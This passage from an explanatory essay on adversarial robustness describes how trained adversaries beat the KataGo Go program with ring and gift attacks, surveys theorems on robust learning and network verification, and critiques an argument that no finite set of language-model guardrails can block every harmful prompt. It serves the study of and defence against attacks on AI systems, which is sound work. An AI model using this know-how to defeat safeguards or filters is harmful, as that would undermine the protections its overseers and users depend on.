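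An unstable prediction is a good reason to use the program cautiously, but unlike a mislabelled cat, it is not in itself an error. Only a laboratory structure of the altered protein can show whether the prediction is wrong, and an attack would keep producing new sequences that need one. Robust accuracy for proteins would therefore be very expensive to measure.

### A Go program and the opponent it handles worst

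In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules fix every legal move and result, so nobody can object that an attack secretly changed the right answer. This eliminates one rival explanation, that the problem statement has a hidden flaw.

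KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network takes a position and produces a list of promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search then plays out possible continuations. The program's strength depends on how many positions the search examines for each move, a number called visits. KataGo learns by playing against itself and training the network to match the results of the search.

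Let $w(K,o)$ be the share of games that KataGo wins against an opponent $o$, and let $D$ be a distribution of ordinary opponents. The two objectives are

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}\big[w(K,o)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{o}\, w(K,o).$$

KataGo is superb when scored on average, and the best human players still need a head start against it. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap. He said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating it consistently even with that help.

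Nobody can compute the second objective, because the minimum is over every possible way of playing. Any trained opponent gives an upper limit on it, just as an attack on a classifier gives an upper limit on robust accuracy. The true minimum is surely low, since Go is far too large for any program to play perfectly. Researchers did not know whether beating KataGo would take a better Go player or just one that could exploit its weaknesses.

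### How the adversary learned to win

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. They used KataGo's training method with two main changes. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a normal program would assume that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use the network's parameters.

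The adversary started out playing randomly, so it would have lost almost every game against a strong program and learned little. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early, weaker version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a set threshold, they moved it on to a later version or let KataGo search more.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary left a few stray stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won on points. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the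 result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They next trained an adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its own chance of winning at over 99%, and often the estimate collapses only one move before the capture. The attack also works on the unpatched program. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, but this adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting.

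More search helped KataGo only a little. The adversary won 82% of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

Yet the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It has no consistent place in a ranking by ordinary strength, because it beats KataGo but loses to amateurs who are weaker than KataGo. This is the clearest sign that it wins by exploiting a particular weakness.

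People can use the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone handicap. Shin, a far stronger player, played more ordinary Go and needed to receive a two-stone handicap to win two games out of three. The matches used different versions of KataGo, but no plausible difference between versions accounts for the eleven-stone gap.

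The ring trick also beats other Go programs, including some whose developers never shared code with the researchers. Players had used KataGo for study and practice since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Such a weakness barely lowers a program's average results, because ordinary opponents rarely create the positions that expose it.

### Defence by hand-made positions

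KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more such positions.

The retraining worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against the retrained KataGo, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks. It won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way.

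Later versions of KataGo had much more of this training, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked two of them in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Their standard was lower than perfect play. They required that KataGo avoid game-losing blunders that an ordinary human player would not make, and that nobody be able to beat it reliably with a small amount of computing. It is natural to measure "small" against the computing used to train KataGo, since a copy of KataGo would win half its games against the original.

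A new ring adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network. The developers added examples of that attack to the training positions, but another ring adversary won 75% of games against the May 2024 network. Training each adversary took at most 13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The December network also had a weakness that involved no rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones in a position where it would normally take one back immediately. The rules forbid taking it back because that would repeat an earlier position, so the adversary can rescue a group that was effectively dead. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by the repetition rule. But in these positions its predictions stay the same whichever version of the rule applies, so it seems not to have learned that the rule matters there. The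 gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

### Defence by repeated rounds

If each defence stops one attack, repeatedly training against new attacks might eventually stop them all. Tseng and colleagues tested this over nine rounds. In each round, they first trained KataGo, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then they trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo.

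With at least 16 visits per move, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier adversaries. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had already faced.

New adversaries still beat the defended KataGo. The one from the final round won 59% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, and its training used 26% as much computing as the defence. Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary without using the intermediate versions of KataGo. It won 81% of games at 512 visits with 5% as much computing as the defence, again by capturing a ring. It was much weaker against deeper search, and its win rate levelled off at 4% at 4,096 visits. The nine rounds therefore made KataGo harder to beat, especially for an adversary that had not trained against those versions.

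The defence also weakened the network in ordinary play. The version from before the nine rounds beat the version from after them in 66% of games, with both at 4,096 visits. Robust classifiers similarly lose accuracy on clean inputs, but in Go the reason can't be a basic conflict between ordinary strength and resistance to attack, because a perfect player would do best at both. The researchers had chosen to devote a large share of training to strange games, and they accepted some loss of ordinary strength.

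### Defence by a different network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points on the board. Its developer, David Wu, suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large rings. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, can relate distant points directly. If the convolutional design caused the weakness, a transformer should not have it.

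Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on games against itself. They estimate that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original ring adversary, which had not trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

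The attack required substantial computation relative to the defence. Its extra training took about 409 days on one graphics processor, compared with 563 for the transformer itself, and that excludes the much larger amount of computation used to train the original adversary. The result is good evidence that convolution does not cause the weakness, but weaker evidence about how easily someone could exploit a transformer with as much training as KataGo.

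| Defended program | New adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
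| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467%, including the original adversary |

The win rates in the table depend on how long each adversary trained and where it started, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, KataGo's official network lost 97% of its games to the best known adversary in 2022 and 75% in May 2024, both at 4,096 visits. At that rate its loss rate would halve about every five years, close to the pace of robust CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because it rests on only two measurements, made with different adversaries.

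### Later attempts at a fix

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two designs in *ResTNet* by alternating convolutional and transformer blocks. Their network cut the success rate of the ring attack from 70% to 24%, but they measured this on positions from the existing attack. Such a test is weak evidence of how the network would fare against a new attack, because the hand-made positions had also cut the same adversary's wins to zero before a new adversary started winning again.

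In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, because the developers kept adding examples. But he calls the weakness "still unsolved" as a research problem. Rings differ in size, in the number of empty points around them, in what they enclose and in which other groups are fighting nearby, and these features combine in too many ways for any list of examples to cover. People usually grasp the idea after a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

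KataGo's *Extra Networks*, the project's list of specially trained networks, refers to training on particular blind spots through 2025. In the summer of 2026 the project released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports that they play significantly better and misread complicated fights less often, which are gains in ordinary strength. Nobody seems to have published an attack trained against the new networks, so it is hard to know whether they resist one. The failure of the 2024 transformer is a reason for doubt, but that network was weaker at Go and trained with much less compute.

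### Old opponents and new ones

The Go experiments separate defence against fixed opponents from defence against opponents chosen in response, while the image scores combine the two. KataGo could learn to beat a fixed opponent, even one that had beaten it 97% of the time, and could learn to beat a whole list of such opponents at once. A requirement to beat every opponent on a list is universally quantified, and training came close to meeting it. Training failed when someone could add to the list after seeing the defence.

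That makes the adaptive adversary look like the larger part of the difficulty, but its effect is hard to separate completely from that of the worst-case quantifier. As with classifiers, adapting helps an attacker only while there are failures left to find. Years of public use had not revealed KataGo's ring weakness before somebody trained an adversary against it.

Go also weakens the explanation based on data, at least in its simplest form. KataGo can generate as many games as its developers can pay for, and the winner of each is certain. But it lacks the right games, and nobody knows which those are until an adversary finds them. Even when 18% of training games came from an adversary, the next adversary found another kind of ring. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large and varied enough collection of attacks might still produce a fully robust program, and their results don't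 rule that out.

The amount of computing needed for measurement is a better explanation. During the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. Researchers who must train a new adversary to learn whether an idea worked will not try many ideas. A standard attack on photographs takes far less computing, yet robust accuracy there is still far below clean accuracy, so slow measurement is unlikely to be the full explanation. But a standard attack takes less computing partly because it can miss errors that a tailored one would find.

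It remains an open question whether more effort would make Go programs robust. Only a handful of people have worked on the problem, with budgets far below what a large company could spend, and their defences did increase the resources needed for a successful attack. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make KataGo impractical to exploit. That hope is harder to sustain for photographs, where thousands of papers have already addressed the problem.

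## What theorems say about the two objectives

The failed defences of image classifiers and Go programs don't show whether better ones are possible. Theorems can settle that question, at least for learning problems simple enough to analyse completely. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) gives four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists; one exists, but learning it takes too many examples; there are enough examples, but learning from them takes too much computation; or researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm. Researchers have proved that each of the first three obstacles occurs in some artificial problem. Whether these results extend to photographs or language models depends on the assumptions behind each proof.

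### The extra examples that robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analyse a problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The inputs of each class form a cloud of points in a space of $d$ dimensions, one centred on a point $\theta$ and the other on $-\theta$. An input $x$ with label $y$ is the centre of its class plus random noise:

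$$x=y\theta+\sigma g,\qquad g\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\qquad \lVert\theta\rVert_2=\sqrt d.$$

If the inputs were photographs, $d$ would be the number of brightness values in each one. The centre's coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$, which may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. A learning algorithm has to estimate $\theta$ from $n$ labelled examples. An attacker may then change each coordinate of a new input by up to $\epsilon$.

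Schmidt and colleagues prove that a single example is very likely to be enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. When the noise is at the top of its range, the number of examples needed for an equally low robust error lies between two limits:

$$c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; C\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d,$$

where $c$ and $C$ do not depend on $d$. The upper limit holds for $\epsilon$ up to 1/4, except that one example is again enough if $\epsilon$ is very small. With fewer examples than the lower limit, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$, about as bad as tossing a coin. More computing power would not help.

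A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 brightness values, so $\sqrt d$ is about 55. The formula also contains $\epsilon^2$ and a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, so robust learning does not necessarily need 55 times as many photographs. With $\epsilon=1/4$, for instance, $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ is about 3.5.

For example, suppose $\sigma$ is 5, so the noise in any single coordinate is much larger than the signal. A simple method multiplies each new input, coordinate by coordinate, with one labelled example and adds up the 3,072 products. A positive total means the two inputs probably belong to the same class. When they do, the signal contributes about 3,072 to the total. The noise mostly cancels out, leaving a standard deviation of about 1,440, so the method misclassifies about 1.7% of inputs.

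An attacker can move every coordinate by 1/4 in the harmful direction, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. They lower the total by about 3,125, slightly more than the whole signal, and raise the error to about 51%. Averaging five labelled examples before the comparison removes much of the noise. The same attack then lowers the total by only about 1,500, and the error is about 1%. This method therefore needs about five examples to be robust, whereas one was nearly enough without an attacker. A photograph twice as wide and twice as high has four times as many brightness values, so the method would need roughly twice as many examples.

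Cleverer methods can do better than this one, but the lower limit applies to all methods. To prove this, Schmidt and colleagues treat $\theta$ as random. After seeing the examples, a learner can at best estimate $\theta$ with some uncertainty. The attacker computes the same estimate, subtracts it from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so the learner cannot use the examples to tell them apart. The attack is allowed as long as no coordinate of the estimate exceeds $\epsilon$. With few examples, the best estimate stays close to zero because the examples are mostly noise.

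The attacker in the Gaussian problem needs the training examples but never looks at the classifier, because one alteration per class works against every learning algorithm. The problem is therefore hard even when the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, whereas in Go, defences mostly failed when someone trained a new opponent after seeing them.

The worked case uses a linear classifier, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, study a quantity that measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels, and so how far their performance on new inputs may fall below their performance in training. They prove that for linear classifiers this quantity is never smaller with an attacker than without one, and that with an attacker it grows with the number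 of coordinates unless the sum of the weights' absolute values is limited. The result bounds how large the shortfall could be, so a particular classifier may do much better.

### A problem where rounding closes the gap

In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, ordinary learning is as difficult as in the first, but the difficulty of robust learning is very different. Every coordinate of an input is either −1 or +1, and it matches the true pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for an ordinary error of 1%. Linear classifiers again need a number of examples that grows roughly as $\sqrt d$ to withstand an attacker.

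Rounding every coordinate to −1 or +1, a non-linear step, removes that extra requirement. If the attacker may move each coordinate by less than 1, no coordinate can change sign, so rounding restores the original input exactly. One example is then enough for robustness too.

The model resembles MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues put a similar fixed step at the front of a network, it needed far fewer MNIST images to become robust. They saw no significant difference on CIFAR-10, which makes sense because colour photographs use the whole range of brightness. So requiring success "for every" perturbation doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Two problems can be equally easy on average and still differ by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ in the examples that robustness requires, depending on the data and on whether someone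 finds the right technique.

### When more data widens a gap

More examples always help in the Gaussian problem, but they can also widen the difference in performance between robust and ordinary classifiers on unaltered inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove this widening in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* for a similar model in which each coordinate has an average signal $\mu$ and noise $\sigma$.

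If $\epsilon$ is larger than $\mu$, the attacker can cancel the signal in every coordinate, so robust training does best by ignoring the coordinates. With more data, the ordinary classifier uses the signal better and the robust classifier ignores it more consistently, so the gap between them keeps growing towards a limit.

If $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\mu$, the gap grows at first and eventually shrinks to zero. The growing stage lasts for at least

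$$\max\Big\{\tfrac32,\;2\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon/\mu}\Big\}\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\Big)^2$$

examples. With noise five times the signal, that is about 37 examples when $\epsilon$ is half of $\mu$ and about 230 when it is 99% of $\mu$.

The theorem concerns how much robustness hurts performance on ordinary inputs, and does not address how well either classifier withstands attack. Its loss function also rewards confident answers instead of just counting mistakes. CIFAR-10 seems to belong to the milder case. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained networks on growing portions of the dataset, and the gap in ordinary error narrowed. They also built a problem in which the best possible classifier is both accurate and robust. Robust training still hurt ordinary accuracy on this problem when examples were few, but adding unlabeled examples mostly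 removed the harm.

### A robust classifier that efficient methods cannot find

Bubeck and colleagues argue that data is probably not the main obstacle. If at least one classifier on a list of $N$ candidates is robust, then with unlimited computing time, one could attack every candidate on every training example and keep the one with the fewest failures. The number of examples needed to expose all the bad candidates grows only as the logarithm of $N$, so a list of $2^d$ candidates requires a number of examples proportional to $d$. At $d=3{,}072$, the examples would be easy to collect, but the number of candidates has 925 digits, which is far too many to search in practice.

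This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound, since $\sqrt d$ is less than $d$. Under both results, robust learning may need more data than ordinary learning, but only by a polynomial factor, one that grows no faster than some fixed power of $d$. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) summarizes this work as showing that robust and ordinary learning need comparable amounts of data if a robust classifier exists and running time is unlimited.

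For their main theorem, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a problem in which the obstacle to robust classification is running time. They start with a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions and choose a few directions at random. Along those directions they plant two well-separated patterns, one for each class, whose mean, variance and many higher moments match those of the Gaussian. A robust classifier exists because the classes are far apart along the chosen directions. Without knowing the directions, however, the patterns are very hard to detect, since the usual statistics are the same for both classes. An efficient algorithm can still learn a simple linear rule that classifies ordinary inputs, but small changes to those inputs make the rule fail.

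The theorem covers learning algorithms that work through statistical queries. Such an algorithm queries the average of some function over the data and receives an answer with a small error, without handling individual examples. Most standard methods fit this description, including gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. Bubeck and colleagues prove that any such algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with $d$ to learn robustly, even if the answers are exponentially precise. Ordinary learning on the same data takes only polynomial time.

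The theorem does not cover some methods, such as classifying an input by its nearest labelled neighbour. Bubeck and colleagues believed their problem was hard for those methods too but could not prove it. A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), replaced the restriction on methods with a standard assumption from cryptography. The robust classifier in the new problem tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves, but no efficient algorithm can learn it if the assumption holds.

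Here the task and the data stay the same, and changing only the scoring rule from average-case to worst-case makes an easy problem intractable. But Bubeck and colleagues hid the useful directions using patterns chosen to defeat statistical methods. Nothing suggests that the features separating cats from dogs are hidden so thoroughly.

### Searching a network for one bad input

Even after someone has trained a robust network, confirming that it is robust may be hard. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. No known method solves all of them quickly,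 and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). The exact question is whether any input in a permitted set makes the network produce an output in a forbidden set. For a photograph, the permitted set contains the allowed alterations and the forbidden set contains the wrong labels.

Each ReLU is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network is a linear function, and standard methods quickly determine whether a bad input fits the pattern. A correct guess of the pattern is therefore easy to check, which puts the problem in NP. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, a number with 91 digits.

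To show that the problem is among the hardest in NP, Sälzer and Lange translate logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make all of them true at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a small piece of network computes "not" as $1-x$ and "or" as

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2-x_3),$$

which gives 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if any of them is 1. Adding up the clauses gives the full count only if every clause is true. Any fast method for finding an input that reaches this count would also solve the puzzle. The problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

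Under the theorem, a guaranteed attack is as hard as a guaranteed defence, because the attacker's task is to find a bad input. An attacker who finds one can show it to anybody, but in general there seems to be no equally short proof that none exists. NP-completeness is a worst-case result, about the most awkward networks anyone could build, so it doesn't settle how widely such proofs are feasible in practice. Katz and colleagues were able to prove several properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs, because many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter.

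### Small changes in high dimensions

Other theorems concern whether robust classifiers exist at all. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, illustrate them with points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. Points in the northern half belong to one class and those in the southern half to the other. Since the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, the average square of its height above the equator is $1/n$. It follows that

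$$P\big(|x_1|\ge n^{-1/4}\big)\le \frac{1}{\sqrt n},$$

where $x_1$ is the height. For $n=3{,}072$, at most 1.8% of points lie more than 0.134 from the equator, and a typical height is only about 0.018. A tiny move carries most points into the other half, although two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart. A move in a random direction would have to be roughly 55 times as long, which is why random noise is such a poor test of robustness.

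The argument applies to every accurate classifier, but it assumes that the data fill the space evenly up to the boundary between the classes. A point that crosses the equator changes class, so the classifier is correct to change its answer, whereas an image of a cat still shows a cat after its pixels change by 8/255. Some of the other theorems that Bastounis and colleagues review make weaker assumptions about the data, but they still require the data to be spread out enough that most points lie close to a boundary.

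Another theorem in the survey concerns two concentric spheres, one for each class. If a classifier errs on even a small fixed fraction of one sphere, an average point on that sphere lies within a distance of about $1/\sqrt n$ of an error. A low average error therefore gives almost no protection against small changes to the input. But the theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and Bubeck and colleagues point out that one is easy to build by measuring each point's distance from the centre.

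Bastounis and colleagues also describe a theorem showing that stability can depend on network size. For any fixed depth and layer sizes, there are well-separated classes on which every accurate network of that size is vulnerable, but some larger network is both accurate and stable. A claim that vulnerability is "inevitable" may therefore apply only to networks below a certain size. The survey acknowledges a gap between these theorems and practical computation.

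Even where a harmful alteration must exist, the attacker has to find it. Seven of the 12 results that Bastounis and colleagues tabulate come with an algorithm for finding it. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs problems in which an attacker with unlimited computing power can often fool a classifier, but one with realistic computing power hardly ever can. Such a classifier fails the worst-case objective as mathematicians write it but would still be safe to use. The paper also proves that this kind of protection requires some problems in NP to be hard on average, much as cryptography does.

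### Vassilev's argument about guardrails

The most recent claim of inevitability concerns language models. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts to block, can withstand every prompt. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the proof, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Vassilev works, then publicised it in June 2026.

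The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev starts from a later version based on the length of computer programs. For each prompt that the policy blocks, he considers the statement that every program that prints it is more than $n$ bits long. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The policy has infinitely many prompts to block, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

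Suppose a program searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof that some blocked prompt can only be printed by a program longer than $n$ bits, and then prints that prompt. The searching program is short because writing down $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, or 20 bits if $n$ is a million. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, a program of 10,020 bits would print a prompt that was proved to need more than a million. This is a contradiction, so no such proof can exist.

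This argument shows that some facts about prompts are unprovable, but those facts concern program length, not harmfulness. A filter can block a prompt without any information about the shortest program that prints it. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt is finite and lets no harmful prompt through. The argument also assumes a way to recognise blocked prompts, because its search program has to run through the list of them. Vassilev gives a second version for models that limit prompt length. The set of prompts is then finite, so a table could in principle hold the right decision for each one. The table would be too large to build, but that obstacle doesn't come from Gödel's theorem.

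The conclusion may still be true of every useful language model. Proving it would require a definition of "harmful" and a minimum share of harmless prompts that the model must answer, since refusing everything is otherwise a perfect defence. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a successful prompt, and recommends constantly searching for new attacks so that finding one eventually takes more resources than attackers have. That goal would make sense even if the proof were sound, because proving that a successful prompt exists puts no limit on the resources needed to find it.

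### What human vision shows

People still recognise the altered photographs that fool networks, which is a strong reason to doubt that robust image classification is impossible. Human vision is far more robust than any network so far. Schmidt and colleagues use this against one family of inevitability theorems, arguing that the theorems' limits apply to human vision as much as to machines and so cannot explain why the two differ. Bubeck and colleagues suggest that the smoothness assumed in one of these theorems may not fit real images.

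The comparison is not quite fair, however, because attackers can compute exactly which pixels to change to mislead a network, and nobody can do that for a person's brain. Alterations tailored to a particular person might mislead that person more often than those designed for networks. Bubeck and colleagues also acknowledge that people's error rate is not zero. Human vision shows that a robust classifier exists, but not how much data and computation it takes to find one, since evolution and years of seeing may have supplied a great deal of both.

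### Random problems as hard as the hardest

An average-case problem can be as hard as a worst-case one. In 1996 the computer scientist Miklós Ajtai proved this for a problem involving lattices. A lattice is the regular grid of points that comes from adding whole-number multiples of a few given vectors. Finding a short vector between grid points is easy in two dimensions, but no known method does it quickly in hundreds of dimensions when the given vectors are long and badly skewed.

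Ajtai's average-case problem uses a table $A$ of random whole numbers, with arithmetic that wraps around at some number $q$. The task is to find small whole numbers $z$, not all zero, such that

$$Az\equiv 0 \pmod q.$$

Ajtai showed that an efficient method for solving a reasonable fraction of these random tables would also find fairly short vectors in every lattice of a corresponding dimension, including the hardest. A fairly short vector is longer than the shortest possible by at most a factor that grows only polynomially with the dimension.

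The proof converts a difficult lattice into random-looking tables. It starts with some long lattice vectors, which mark out a cell of the grid, and divides the cell into many small boxes, $q$ along each side. It then draws random arrows that are short compared with those vectors but long enough that their endpoints, when shifted back into the original cell, are spread almost evenly across it. The position of each endpoint's box gives one column of a table, and the table looks random. A solution $z$ gives small multipliers for the arrows, and adding the multiplied arrows, with small corrections for rounding, produces a lattice vector. Because the arrows are short and the multipliers small, this vector is shorter than those at the start. Repeating the process shortens the vectors further.

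A benchmark made of random tables would have exact rules, answers that anyone can check by multiplication, unlimited free examples, and no opponent adapting to the solver. Yet cryptographers rely on problems of this kind because they expect almost no progress on them. An average-case objective therefore does not make a problem easy, even when it is precise and simple to score. Requiring a method to work for every lattice adds little difficulty here, because a method that handles random tables handles every lattice too. No one knows of an equivalent of Ajtai's disguise for photographs, a way to turn any attacked image into a random ordinary one while preserving the answer.

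### A higher price or slower progress

If robustness required more examples, progress would be delayed but not necessarily slower afterwards. If it took 55 times as much data, for example, researchers would have to double their training sets almost six times, after which robust error could fall as quickly as ordinary error did. Progress would stay slow only if nobody could supply the data. By contrast, no realistic budget would ever meet an exponential need for computation.

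These two obstacles are hard to tell apart by looking at a single network. Raghunathan and colleagues report on an adversarially trained network that withstood attacks on all of its CIFAR-10 training photographs but on only 45.8% of new ones. Schmidt and colleagues interpret a similar result as a sign that the dataset is too small. But in the problem that Bubeck and colleagues constructed, a network could also memorise its training examples and then fail on new ones for lack of computation. Adding data should help a great deal if the dataset is too small, but very little if the obstacle is computation.

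In the problem that Bubeck and colleagues studied, no efficient statistical method does meaningfully better than guessing. Robust classification on CIFAR-10 is not that hard overall, since robust accuracy has reached 75% and guessing gets 10%. Part of the task may still be that hard, if some photographs depend on features that efficient methods cannot learn, but no theorem shows that such photographs exist. The proofs support the view that robustness on photographs is harder to achieve than ordinary accuracy, but they do not predict the slow progress of the past decade.

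## Why a worst-case score is hard to measure

The theorems do not rule out that progress was slow simply because researchers could not tell which of their defences worked. Ordinary accuracy is routine to measure, but published figures for robust accuracy have often turned out to be wrong, and nearly always too high.

### Sampling and searching

To measure ordinary accuracy, a researcher draws random test images and counts the mistakes. If the true accuracy is $p$, the accuracy measured on $n$ images has a standard error of

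$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 images, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, so the measured figure lies within one point of the true one at least 19 times out of 20. This holds regardless of how many possible images there are or how the classifier works.

Random sampling is very unlikely to find a rare worst case. If a system errs on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss the error, and a tester would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance of finding it. A million tests without a failure show that the average failure rate is very probably below three in a million, but they provide almost no evidence about the worst input.

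An optimiser can quickly find a failure that random testing would almost always miss. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 brightness values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by +1 or −1, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker may move every value up or down by $\epsilon$. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically shifts by about $55\epsilon$. A photograph whose total is $333\epsilon$ from the threshold is then six standard deviations away from an error, so about one random change in a billion fools the classifier. But an attacker who knows the signs can push every value in the harmful direction in a single step, which shifts the total by $3{,}072\epsilon$, about nine times as far as necessary.

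Deep networks are harder to search because the gradient describes a network's behaviour only near the current image. An attack that follows the gradient can get stuck at a correctly classified image while errors remain elsewhere in the perturbation set. The tester then sees a high robust accuracy and cannot tell whether the classifier is robust or the attack missed its errors.

Carlini's talk slides, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, show the two kinds of evaluation as short programs that differ in one place. The ordinary program runs the model on the test images, while the other runs it on the output of an attack that takes the test images and the model as input. Each model is therefore tested on its own set of images, and its score depends partly on how good the attack was.

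Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certificate gives a lower limit, because a proof can fail even where the classifier is in fact robust:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Occasionally the two limits almost meet. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested an MNIST digit classifier with robustness certificates. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%. New attacks lowered this to 93.96%, and the certificates guarantee 93.32%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points. The gap is usually much wider, as Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*.

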